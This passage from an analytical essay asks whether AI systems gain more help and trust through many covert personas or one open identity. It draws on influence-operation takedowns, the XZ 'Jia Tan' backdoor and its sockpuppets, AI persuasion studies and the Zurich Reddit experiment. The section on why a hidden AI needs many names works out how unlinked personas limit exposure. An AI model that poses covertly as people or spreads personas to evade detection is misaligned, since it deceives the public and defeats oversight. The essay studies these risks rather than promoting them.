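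Investigators also learn more about operators who write things down. The Dark Clark operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors, and these reports described the emails to the schools. Without the reports, OpenAI might never have connected an event at a Peruvian school with a fake recording in Bolivia. A less careful investigation might have attributed only the website to Dark Clark.

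The operations also differed in their spending and goals. One paid salaries, another apparently had hundreds of staff, and the rest may have been a few people with ChatGPT accounts. OpenAI didn't disclose how many accounts Bogus Bylines or Dark Clark used, and none of the operators' budgets are public. It's therefore impossible to say which method won more help per dollar or per hour of work.

Most of these results come from OpenAI, which, like Meta, chooses what to publish. Nimmo, who devised the Breakout Scale, wrote OpenAI's June report on the Chinese operations. He knows how to apply his own scale, but a second opinion would be useful. OpenAI has also been raising money for data centres, and could benefit if people thought that foreign agents were behind the opposition to them. OpenAI doesn't claim this in the report, and found little sign that the fake Americans had any effect. That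 finding is less convenient for the company than the opposite one would have been, so the low rating is probably more reliable than a high one from OpenAI would be.

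## What happens when many personas are used to build up one?

An operator can also combine the two approaches, using easily made amplifier accounts to win help for one main identity. The amplifiers can express a need ("we badly need someone to run this"), praise the main identity ("she rebuilt my aunt's roof last year") or apply pressure ("why is this taking so long?"). Nobody has to trust them with anything, so they don't need much history.

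The experiments with seeded donations and signatures suggest that a few early supporters can attract others. Puppets gain nothing by praising one another on a site that measures trust by maximum flow, but many sites have weaker checks, and many overworked volunteers don't check carefully either.

### Two and a half years as "Jia Tan"

In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending patches, or proposed code changes, to XZ Utils, a free compression program included in many versions of Linux. Lasse Collin ran the project as an unpaid hobby. Jia Tan eventually became a maintainer, one of the people who control the official version, and in 2024 added a hidden backdoor that would have let an attacker run commands on many Linux servers without logging in. Most of the dates below come from *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), by the programmer Russ Cox.

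| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 29 October 2021 | Jia Tan sends a first, harmless patch to the project's mailing list |
| 7 February 2022 | Collin adds code under Jia Tan's email address to the project for the first time |
| 22 April 2022 | "Jigar Kumar" complains that one of Jia Tan's patches is still waiting. Collin has already accepted four others |
| 19 May 2022 | "Dennis Ens" asks whether anyone still maintains the Java version. Collin apologises for being slow and says Jia Tan "might have a bigger role in the future" |
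| 27 May to 22 June 2022 | Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens send five more emails criticising the pace or urging a change of maintainer |
| 29 June 2022 | Collin calls Jia Tan "practically a co-maintainer already" |
| 30 November 2022 | Collin lists Jia Tan as a maintainer |
| 30 December 2022 | Jia Tan adds changes to the official code directly |
| 23–24 February 2024 | Jia Tan adds the backdoor and publishes a version containing it |
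| 25 March 2024 | Several little-known accounts ask Debian, a major version of Linux, to adopt the newest release |
| 28 March 2024 | Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, reports the backdoor |

Freund had noticed that logging in to a test machine took half a second too long, according to FOSS Force's *The XZ Backdoor Long Con Chronicled in 'Half a Second'* (2026). He wasn't investigating Jia Tan. As of July 2026, nobody had yet identified the person or group behind that name.

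Most of Jia Tan's work before the attack was real. In *Wolves in the Repository*, Przymus and Durieux (2025) classified every line that Jia Tan changed and found more documentation and translation than code. They suspect automatic translation because Jia Tan translated into so many languages. Jia Tan also reviewed other people's code reasonably well, answered users' questions and took over announcing new releases. Only eight changes were malicious. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) reports that Jia Tan wrote more than 500 patches for several projects. *Beneath the Mask* (2025) notes that most of the legitimate contributions to XZ are still in the program.

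Jia Tan earned trust as a newcomer by doing useful work, though not all of it was difficult. Language models can now check grammar, fix warnings and translate text cheaply, and Przymus and Durieux expect attackers to use them for such work to build false credibility.

### Were the complainers sockpuppets?

The emails from Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens are in a public archive, so their contents and dates are not in doubt. We can only infer that the same operator sent them and ran Jia Tan. *Closing the Chain* (2025) calls Kumar and Ens "suspected sock puppet accounts", which seems about right.

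The main evidence that the senders were fake comes from the journalist Brian Krebs, who noticed that many of their email addresses appeared nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data from hacked websites, and were never used to write to the list again. The accounts used to lobby Debian in March 2024 had addresses of a similar form, a name followed by three digits. One belonged to "Hans Jansen", who in June 2023 had contributed a feature that the backdoor later relied on.

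On the other hand, Przymus and Durieux found no direct links between the accounts, and they say Jansen's feature may have been a genuine improvement. People sometimes create a new address for a mailing list. Eight newcomers wrote to the XZ list while Jia Tan was gaining trust, and six of them were active only during that period. Only two newcomers pressed Collin to do more, so at least four of those six took no part in the campaign. The complaints also had some basis, since Collin apologised for his slowness.

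The requests to Debian are harder to explain innocently. Two weeks after the backdoored version was released, strangers with no online history asked for it. The operator probably used sockpuppets in 2024, which makes it more likely that the people who complained in 2022 were sockpuppets too. If they weren't, real people happened to give Jia Tan the same help.

### Did the work or the pressure win control?

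Collin had accepted four of Jia Tan's patches before anyone complained. The timeline lists six complaints, but only one came before he first mentioned a bigger role for Jia Tan. Apart from that complaint, he had received only a question about the Java version, sent the same day he mentioned the role.

Collin became more definite about Jia Tan's role as the complaints arrived. On 8 June he wrote that Jia Tan would "perhaps" have a bigger role and added "we'll see". Three weeks later he described Jia Tan as practically a co-maintainer. But Jia Tan had also been helping him privately during this time, which could explain the change equally well. The pressure also didn't give Jia Tan immediate control, since Jia Tan didn't add changes directly until December, six months after the last complaint.

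The emails mainly told Collin that he was failing and said little in Jia Tan's favour. After Collin mentioned his long-term mental health problems, Dennis Ens expressed sympathy, told him that "the community desires more" and suggested that he hand over one of his two projects. This pressure made it harder for Collin to carry on alone, and Jia Tan was the obvious person to take over. A crowd of personas can therefore help the main identity without vouching for it.

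Pressure from personas with little record of contributing was less successful elsewhere. *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert for Social Engineering* (Ginn and Arasaratnam, 2024) describes a series of similar emails sent under different names to the OpenJS Foundation, which hosts widely used JavaScript projects. The emails demanded urgent but unspecified security fixes and asked the foundation to make their author or authors maintainers of a project to which they had contributed little. The foundation gave none of them access. It also noticed that the email addresses associated with the senders' GitHub accounts overlapped, so using several names helped expose the attempt.

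The comparison is imperfect because OpenJS had a council and written security policies, while XZ had one tired volunteer. Still, it supports the view that Jia Tan's work was essential and that the pressure, at most, made the handover happen sooner. Collin could probably say more about this than anyone. He says on Tukaani, the project's website, that he is writing an article on how the backdoor got in. Przymus and Durieux had no access to his private conversations with Jia Tan.

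### How sockpuppets support one another

XZ is a single, very unusual case. In *An Army of Me*, Kumar, Leskovec and colleagues (2017) studied ordinary sockpuppets in the comment sections of nine websites, including CNN, Breitbart and a Korean pop music site, using data on 2.9 million users and 62.7 million posts. (The first author, Srijan Kumar, has no connection with "Jigar Kumar".) The researchers counted two accounts as sockpuppets of one person if, in at least three discussions, both had posted from the same internet address within 15 minutes of each other. This produced 3,656 sockpuppets in 1,623 groups, most with only two accounts.

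One account in each sockpuppet group usually wrote most of the comments. On average, the secondary account in a pair voted on the main account's posts 14.2 times, while the main account voted on the secondary account's posts 4.5 times. Random pairs of ordinary users voted on each other's posts 0.4 times. Nearly 99% of the votes between sockpuppets were favourable, but so were 95% of ordinary users' votes.

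Open support was less common in the comments themselves. About 30% of sockpuppets agreed with their partner or argued with its critics, 60% stayed neutral and 10% disagreed with it. Kumar and colleagues suggest that some of the disagreement was meant to attract attention or to make the opposing side look foolish. Supporters were more likely than those who disagreed to use a name clearly different from their partner's (74% compared with 58%), which makes sense if they were trying to create an appearance of agreement.

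The other users were not very impressed:

| | Sockpuppets | Comparable ordinary users |
|---|---|---|
| Share of votes on their posts that were negative | 51% | 43% |
| Posts that users reported | 5% | 2.6% |
| Posts that moderators deleted | 11% | 8% |
| Accounts that moderators blocked | 9% | 7% |

Most of these people probably hadn't noticed they were dealing with sockpuppets. The sockpuppets swore more and favoured political topics, so users may just have disliked their comments. Occasionally somebody did notice. In one exchange, a sockpuppet called a blog possibly the best it had ever read, its partner thanked it, and another user replied, "quit talking to yourself".

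The study also tested how well a program could find these accounts. Given one account, the program was not much better than guessing at whether it was a sockpuppet (AUC 0.68). The AUC rose to 0.91 when the program started from a known sockpuppet and had to choose between its partner and a similar ordinary user. The 0.91 is probably too high, because Kumar and colleagues defined sockpuppets partly by their habit of posting in the same discussions, and the program then used shared discussions as a clue. Operators who changed their internet address between accounts would not have appeared in the data.

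Even so, the gap between the two scores shows that a supporting account may look ordinary by itself, but the more it helps its partner, the more evidence it gives an investigator. The study didn't measure whether the extra votes brought the main account more readers or more support from real people, so we can't tell whether they were worth the risk of detection.

### The "Mother-Child" network

A for-hire operation based in Israel used the same division of labour on a much larger scale, and its operators called the method "Mother-Child". In 2026, Meta removed the network's 215 Facebook accounts, 1,044 Instagram accounts and four Facebook Pages. The main accounts, or mothers, posed as local news sources, religious organisations, activists and civic groups in at least eight countries. Clusters of automated accounts, the children, used an AI service to write comments that fitted each post. The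 comments made the main accounts look busy, which was meant to help their posts reach more people.

The network criticised candidates before France's 2026 municipal elections, posted anti-immigrant messages in Britain and Australia, and took sides in the politics of Togo and Gabon. Meta thinks several clients were paying for this material.

About 248,000 accounts followed at least one of the network's Instagram accounts, but it isn't clear how many belonged to real people. Even if all the network's Instagram accounts followed a mother, they would make up less than half a per cent of the total, but the operators could also have bought followers. Large follower counts often include fakes. *Meta убрала 17 тысяч ботов из подписчиков Нетаниягу в Instagram* (NEWSru.co.il, 2026) reports that Meta removed 17,000 fake followers from the Instagram account of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu,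 in June 2026.

Four other networks in the same Meta report give some idea of how much the children contributed. Follower totals that combine Facebook and Instagram are upper limits, because some people may have followed accounts on both.

| Network | Accounts and Pages removed | Fake accounts used as amplifiers | Spending on ads | Followers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother-Child | 1,263 | Yes | About $100 | Up to 280,500 |
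| Iran, aimed at Azerbaijan | 118 | Yes | None reported | Up to 100,800 |
| Ukraine and Bulgaria | 88 | Yes | None reported | About 500 |
| France and Spain, aimed at France and West and Central Africa | 38 | None described | About $21,400 | Up to 189,600 |
| Iran, aimed at the US | 35 | None described | None reported | About 79,400 |

The Mother-Child network had the most followers and spent almost nothing on ads, so the comments may have been a cheap substitute for advertising. But amplifiers don't guarantee an audience. The Ukrainian and Bulgarian network had two separate groups of them and attracted about 500 followers on Instagram. The Iranian network aimed at Americans attracted nearly 80,000 followers with 35 accounts, some of which ran political meme pages and tagged real journalists and politicians to propose working together. These networks had different subjects, budgets and lifespans,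 so the effect of amplification can't be isolated from the table. Meta also doesn't report that any of the followers voted, gave money or did anything else for the operators.

The basic method predates the AI tools. In 2019 Facebook removed 265 accounts, Pages, groups and events belonging to Archimedes Group, an Israeli lobbying firm that had used fake accounts to run Pages and increase their engagement. OODA Loop reports that Archimedes had about 2.8 million followers, ten times the Mother-Child total. An operator in 2019 had to write or reuse comments, whereas the children could produce a relevant comment for every post.

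### What each supporter puts at risk

An operator can give every account a separate device and payment method, but amplifiers have to support the main account in public, by following it or by liking or commenting on its posts. Anyone who looks at enough of these interactions can see that the same accounts keep turning up.

In 2024 this helped outsiders find a campaign by STOIC, an Israeli political marketing firm. CyberScoop reported that the researcher Marc Owen Jones and the Digital Forensic Research Lab spotted more than 160 accounts on Facebook, X and Instagram that seemed to exist mainly to boost one other account. Meta removed 510 Facebook accounts, 32 Instagram accounts, 11 Pages and a group. According to Calcalist's *Meta shuts down Israeli network pushing AI-generated propaganda in U.S. and Canada*, the network had only begun to build an audience, so the support was noticed before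 it had helped much.

Meta found the Mother-Child network while investigating suspicious activity in the region, and it doesn't say that the children exposed the network. But the operators ran every client's campaign the same way, and the clients shared the consequences. VIGINUM, France's agency for countering foreign digital interference, described a similar pattern at BlackCore, an Israeli company that it linked to interference in the French municipal elections. The agency believes the same methods also appeared in Angola, Togo, Scotland and New York, according to Telegrafi's *France uncovers international scandal*. Some of these places are also on Meta's list, but this doesn't prove that the two investigations found the same operation.

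A visible connection to fake followers doesn't prove that the main account's owner runs them, however, because anyone can buy them for a rival. If a platform removed every account with fake supporters, people could easily silence their enemies by buying them fake followers. In Netanyahu's case, Meta removed the followers and left the main account up. Investigators usually need more evidence, such as shared devices or payments, to show that the owner also runs the followers.

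The model of linked accounts can show how much this matters. Suppose again that investigators find each account at a rate of 2% a month. An operator keeps *a* amplifiers running, replaces any that fall, and faces a probability *q* that the discovery of an amplifier will lead investigators to the main account. Then:

*main account's monthly risk = 2% × (1 + a × q)*

Amplifiers shorten the main account's average life by a factor of 1 + a × q, so they are worth having only if they raise the help it receives each month by more than that factor:

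| Amplifiers | If every discovery exposes the main account | If one in ten does | If one in 100 does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 times | 1.2 times | 1.02 times |
| 100 | 101 times | 11 times | 2 times |
| 1,000 | 1,001 times | 101 times | 11 times |

If people trust the main account more as it ages, these figures must be squared. A hundred amplifiers that expose it one time in 100 would have to quadruple the help it receives each month, instead of doubling it. In the experiments with seeded donations and signatures, early support never came close to multiplying later support elevenfold. A ranking algorithm that promotes busy accounts might do so, and the Mother-Child operators were presumably hoping for that.

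The formula assumes the amplifiers work for as long as the main account does, and this is where XZ differed most from the Mother-Child network. An Instagram page needs new comments on every post, but Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens wrote to Collin for only two months and then disappeared. Jia Tan kept the position for more than a year. At the invented rate of 2% a month, two accounts working for two months would add about an 8% chance of discovery, even if finding either one were certain to expose Jia Tan. The old emails stayed in the archive, but nobody seems to have had a reason to examine them until Freund found the backdoor.

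Fake accounts therefore help a trusted identity most when a few of them can influence one decision with lasting benefits, and when the identity already has something real to offer. They become dangerous when the operator needs hundreds of them to keep supporting the same name month after month, because each extra account helps less while the risk keeps growing.

The danger is also greater for someone who can't abandon their name. When the XZ backdoor came to light, the operator lost a fake identity. Collin, a real person who had been deceived, had to check nearly three years of Jia Tan's changes. GitHub suspended both accounts and took five days to restore Collin's.

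## Does an AI have to choose between many personas and one identity?

Lasse Collin fell behind on patches because he was one volunteer with two projects and little spare time. Anyone who builds trust under a single name eventually has this problem, because the people who trust them expect replies. Operators who wanted to befriend thousands of strangers therefore needed many workers, and each worker could easily play several people. An AI can do this under one name, because many copies of a model can answer people at the same time and each copy can look up what the person said last time.

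### One name in millions of conversations

In the flood-relief example, the 1,000 strangers had to approach 20,000 people a week to get the 20 gifts that the known organiser got by approaching 1,000. If AI let her hold 20,000 conversations a week under her own name, she would get 400 gifts at the same success rate. That rate would probably fall as she ran out of people who had heard of her, but it would have to fall by 95% before she got as few gifts as the strangers.

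The fundraising study by Hackenburg and colleagues used professional canvassers from a firm whose canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. A donation conversation in the study took about ten minutes, so 10,000 copies of a model could together hold that many conversations in the same ten minutes. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots each week.

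Holden Karnofsky, who writes about risks from AI, estimated in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that whoever trains the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. Those copies could all work under one name, so the estimate doesn't imply hundreds of millions of personas.

But an AI that can answer 20,000 people may not be able to reach them. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that platforms control access through authentication and verification, and that people differ far more in what they see than in how strongly it persuades them. Extra accounts can still help an operator send more first messages or get into more groups. People may also value attention less when it takes no effort to give. A donor who knows that an organiser's assistant is having 20,000 similar chats may feel less obliged to the organiser than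 a donor she phoned herself.

### Why a hidden AI still needs many names

No human can hold 10,000 conversations at once, so an AI that poses as one person has to hold back or risk giving itself away. Each conversation also adds a small chance that somebody will notice something wrong and make it public:

*chance of exposure = 1 − (1 − p)^c*

Here c is the number of conversations and p is the chance that any one of them leads to exposure. If p is one in 100,000, the chance of exposure is 1% after 1,000 conversations, 63% after 100,000, and above 99.99% after a million.

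If the operator divided the million conversations among 1,000 personas, it should still expect about ten exposures, but it would lose only one persona to each if nothing links them. This gives a hidden AI a reason to use many names, and that reason doesn't apply to a human with one persona and a few hundred contacts.

An AI that openly says it is an AI can use one name for all its conversations, so everyone it deals with can check what it has done for others. Whether this wins more cooperation than using many fake personas depends on how much less people will do for something they know is an AI.

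### Changing opinions openly

Openly identified AI can change people's opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models talk to 76,977 UK adults about 707 political issues. Conversations with GPT-4o moved opinions 41% more than a 200-word message by the same model. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 52%. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

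Adapting the model to each person's views and background added less than half a percentage point on average. This weakens one argument for using many personas, that each audience needs its own messenger. But the researchers tested only part of that argument, because they personalised what the model argued and didn't have it pose as a different person for each participant.

The techniques that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Inaccuracy does more harm to an identity that is meant to last, because its errors stay on its record, than to a persona that will disappear next week.

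People can be persuaded even when they know someone is trying to persuade them. Nature Asia's *Chatbots may influence voting intentions* (2025) describes experiments by Lin and colleagues in which an AI argued for a candidate in a national election. The 2,306 Americans who took part knew it would try to persuade them. According to Scientific American, it moved them a couple of points on a 100-point scale, which David Rand, one of the researchers, said was more than one would expect from campaign ads. The effects in Canada and Poland were larger. The experiments measured how people felt about the candidates and how they intended to vote, not how they actually voted.

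### Getting costly help openly

The evidence is weaker for requests that take more effort. In the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues also let people click a button up to 100 times to earn money for the charity behind the petition. Talking to the AI raised the average by only 2.3 clicks, and the effect was no longer statistically significant when one of the eight petitions was excluded. The AI's effect on actions was also concentrated among people who already supported the cause. Such an AI may therefore be more useful to an organiser with a list of past supporters than to a network of strangers.

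The best result on money comes from comparing the AI with canvassers. Compared with people who had an unrelated chat, people who talked to the AI gave Save the Children 21p more of a £1 bonus, and people who talked to a canvasser gave about 7p more. But Hackenburg and colleagues didn't tell people whether they were talking to a human or an AI, so the result doesn't show how well an AI would raise money if people knew it was an AI. The amounts were also tiny. Between 2016 and 2023, the canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 for the same charity from 22,583 donors, or about £36.50 each.

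| Experiment | What people knew about the AI | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| US election | That it was an AI and would try to persuade them | Candidate preference, by about 2 points out of 100 |
| Petitions | That it was an AI, but not that it wanted them to sign | Signing, by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points |
| Save the Children | Nothing, since the researchers didn't say | Donations, by 21p out of £1 |

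None of these experiments combined full openness with an expensive request. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-written didn't make them less persuasive, but agreeing with an AI's argument is much easier than sending it money.

The effects also fade. When the researchers offered people a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect any effect on donations. The AI's effect on political opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months. Unlike a deleted persona, a lasting identity can contact the same person again, but it isn't known whether repeated conversations would sustain the effects.

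A few AI agents have asked the public for help under their own names. In 2025 the AI Village, a public project by the group AI Digest, gave four agents computers and asked them to raise money for charity. They raised about $2,000 in a month. In a later round, agents tried to gather 100 people in person to celebrate a story they had written, and 23 came to a park in San Francisco. The largest known gift of this kind came from one person, the investor Marc Andreessen, who sent $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, an AI account on X, in 2024.

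These cases show that some people will give money and time to something they know is an AI. But the agents were all novelties, and people may have contributed partly for the spectacle. Known humans were also behind both projects. An AI that asks for $50,000 after many others have done the same will probably find it harder to get.

### The University of Zurich experiment on Reddit

The most direct test of hidden AI personas on a real site took place on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Someone who changes their mind awards a "delta" to the person who persuaded them. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich used 34 accounts to post AI-written replies without telling anyone.

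According to *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026), language models wrote 16 possible replies to each post and another model chose the best, which the account posted after a random delay. Some replies were generic. Others drew on the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which a model had guessed from their earlier posts. A third kind came from a model trained on comments that had won deltas.

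The team claimed in its draft paper that the AI replies changed people's minds three to six times as often as human ones. Publicly reported totals range from 6 to 12 deltas per account. The average account posted about 46 comments, so if those totals are typical, between 13% and 26% of comments earned a delta. However, the totals may leave out less successful accounts, and nobody randomly assigned posts to human or AI commenters. Awarding a delta takes a few seconds, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether people would give help that takes much more time, effort or money.

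The experiment used dozens of personas, but it didn't test how people respond to several at once. The public archive contains 1,532 AI comments in 1,515 discussions, so at most 17 discussions can have had more than one AI comment, and nearly everyone who argued with the AI met a single persona.

One account could even have posted all the comments, at about 13 a day, which a keen human could manage. But it couldn't have claimed so many different lives, because anyone who opened its profile would have seen the claims contradict each other. Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to label the comments and found that 43% claimed a personal identity, such as a profession or an experience of trauma. Even spread across the accounts, these claims averaged about 20 per account.

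An openly identified AI can't claim to be a trauma counsellor, so it would have to give up this method. It could still appeal to outside sources such as laws or research, which was the most common method and appeared in 75% of the comments. About 65% appealed to personal experience. Jaidka and Ahmed contrast this with earlier research, which found that most human-written arguments in the forum made no claim to authority. They didn't test which comments won deltas, so it isn't clear whether the invented experiences persuaded anyone or whether the persuasion came mostly from the facts.

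The team itself disclosed the experiment to the forum's moderators on 17 March 2025, after it had finished, and the moderators told users on 26 April. Reddit banned all the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The lead researcher received a formal warning, and the team's paper was withdrawn. Using 34 names didn't protect the team once one message connected them, and the damage extended to the researchers' own identity, which they couldn't replace.

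### "Hundreds" of agents or 35 accounts?

In September 2026 the New York Times reported on what officials and researchers described as some of the first influence campaigns that AI agents ran almost from start to finish. According to The Indian Express, which carried the story, operators in Iran, China and Israel turned freely available Chinese models into agents and deployed "hundreds" of them. The agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with posts. Anews' *Iran, China used AI agents in novel influence campaigns* (2026) calls the campaigns relatively crude.

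The Iranian campaign closely resembles the small network aimed at Americans that Meta had described a month earlier:

| | New York Times | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Who the accounts posed as | Ordinary Americans in major cities | Activists, students and graphic designers in cities such as Atlanta and San Diego |
| What they did | Shared memes, criticised Republicans, tagged journalists and politicians | The same |
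| Followers | Nearly 80,000 | About 79,400 |
| Size | "Hundreds" of agents across the campaigns | 35 accounts |
| Use of AI | Agents opened and ran the accounts | AI made some of the content |

The two reports probably describe the same operation, though neither confirms it. The difference in size may be smaller than it looks, because the "hundreds" seems to cover several countries' campaigns and Meta counted only accounts on its own platforms. Several agents could also have shared one account, with one writing posts and another answering comments.

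The disagreement about agents is harder to explain. Meta's report doesn't mention agents in this case, and Meta said in August that it hadn't seen criminals or states use them extensively. Meta may not have been able to tell, since it sees what an account does but not what software runs it. Or the officials who spoke to the newspaper may have had evidence from elsewhere. Both could also be right, because a handful of experimental campaigns wouldn't amount to extensive use.

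If the two are the same, the agents in the best-followed campaign in the story succeeded by running a small number of accounts that people chose to follow. The campaign's 31 Instagram accounts would have averaged about 2,600 followers each, assuming nobody followed more than one.

An Israeli company, IntelEye, tried something closer to a swarm. Okaz, a Saudi newspaper summarising the same story, reports that the company bought 10,000 accounts, of which about 1,000 were active, and had little success engaging users. Zee News' *AI से चल रहा फेक अकाउंट्स का नेटवर्क!* (2026) reports that Meta found and removed most of the accounts connected to the operation. IntelEye says it was testing the safety of AI models and doesn't run influence campaigns, a position that also gives it a reason to play down the results.

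The 35 Iranian accounts attracted nearly 80,000 followers, while IntelEye's roughly 1,000 accounts attracted little interest. The comparison is weak, because the Iranian accounts posted memes for Americans, while IntelEye's joined discussions about Israel's coming elections and may have had much less time. Nobody has reported that either campaign got anyone to give money, do work or vote. Meta also doesn't say whether any journalist or politician agreed to work with the Iranian accounts.

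### How much can human pseudonyms tell us about AI?

Several people have gotten a lot of help under invented names. Satoshi Nakamoto, the unknown inventor of Bitcoin, attracted volunteer programmers without appearing in person. Jia Tan gained control of XZ, and "Mia Clark" employed researchers who had never met her. These cases can support opposite predictions about AI.

Human cases may understate what an AI could do, because a person behind a pseudonym has limited time. An operator with enough computing power could use AI to try Jia Tan's approach on 1,000 software projects at once. Even a 1% success rate would mean ten compromised projects, so an AI would depend less on the luck of finding one exhausted maintainer.

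But more labour wouldn't necessarily make each attempt faster. Collin listed Jia Tan as a maintainer thirteen months after Jia Tan's first patch, and much of that time depended on Collin. A thousand simultaneous attempts might each take just as long, because each maintainer would want to see how the newcomer behaved too.

A single contributor who offered to take over 1,000 projects would attract attention, and each refusal would be public. Using a different name for each project would hide the pattern, but each name would start without a record. An openly identified AI could do useful work on all 1,000 projects under one name, and each maintainer could see its work on the others. It would then have a much stronger record than Jia Tan's, though maintainers might accept the work and still refuse to give an AI control.

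The human cases may also overstate what an AI could do, because we mostly hear about the pseudonyms that succeeded. Many of them also relied on things that conversation alone can't provide. North Korea's remote workers needed helpers in the US, and Mia Clark needed a way to pay wages. An AI can hire helpers too, but each one is another person who might expose it, and someone still has to sign the contracts.

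Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish capability from power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, and argue that society can let AI become more capable without letting it become correspondingly powerful. Holding a million conversations is a capability, but having a bank account, a job or control of a software project is closer to power, and other people usually decide whether to grant it.

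Karnofsky's copies would certainly produce more requests for those things, and some people would say yes. How much the copies gain overall depends on whether the people and institutions that grant access become more careful as requests multiply. Human precedents probably understate what AI can do to get small donations and signatures, where one conversation may be enough. Those precedents are a better guide to jobs and privileged access, where someone else controls the timing and may want to meet the applicant.

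### Everyone is talking to the same name

If an AI has a single identity, one scandal can affect all its conversations at once. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) measured the effect of a mild attack of this kind. In the study, 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT about a mistaken economic belief they held, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources aligned with the party opposing their own, alongside a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with one of that party's politicians.

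The warning made ChatGPT 28% less persuasive. Among people who had held the mistaken belief strongly, the share who completely changed their minds fell from 34% to 22%. People who saw the warning stayed interested in the conversation and wrote and argued more, but afterwards they were less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again.

A critic would have to discredit 1,000 apparently unconnected personas one by one, but a platform that discovers they are connected can remove them all. Most of ChatGPT's influence survived the warning, and an openly identified AI can answer the accusation under the same name. However, the experiment tested only a short message about bias, and proof that an AI had stolen donations would presumably do far more damage.

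Mistakes can also spread quickly under one name, since copies of the same model may repeat a false claim to thousands of people, few of whom would notice. In the persuasion experiments with debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between how many of a speaker's claims were false and whether people thought the speaker had made things up. The errors could therefore build up for months until a journalist checked a few transcripts and called every past conversation into question.

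Both approaches are also vulnerable to the company that controls the model. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI developers could decide which positions their models will argue for, and such a change would alter every conversation at once. Using many personas doesn't avoid this problem if they all run on the same company's model. OpenAI, for example, closed the ChatGPT accounts of operators who ran such personas. Using several models or running an open one would reduce the risk under either approach.

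An AI could also divide its work among a few openly connected names, such as one for raising money and another for hiring, much as companies use separate brands. This wouldn't deceive anyone, and a complaint about the hiring service might not put off donors. But in the experiment by Song and colleagues, people who talked to groups of AI agents seem to have thought of the agents as one system, so trouble under one name could easily spread to the others.
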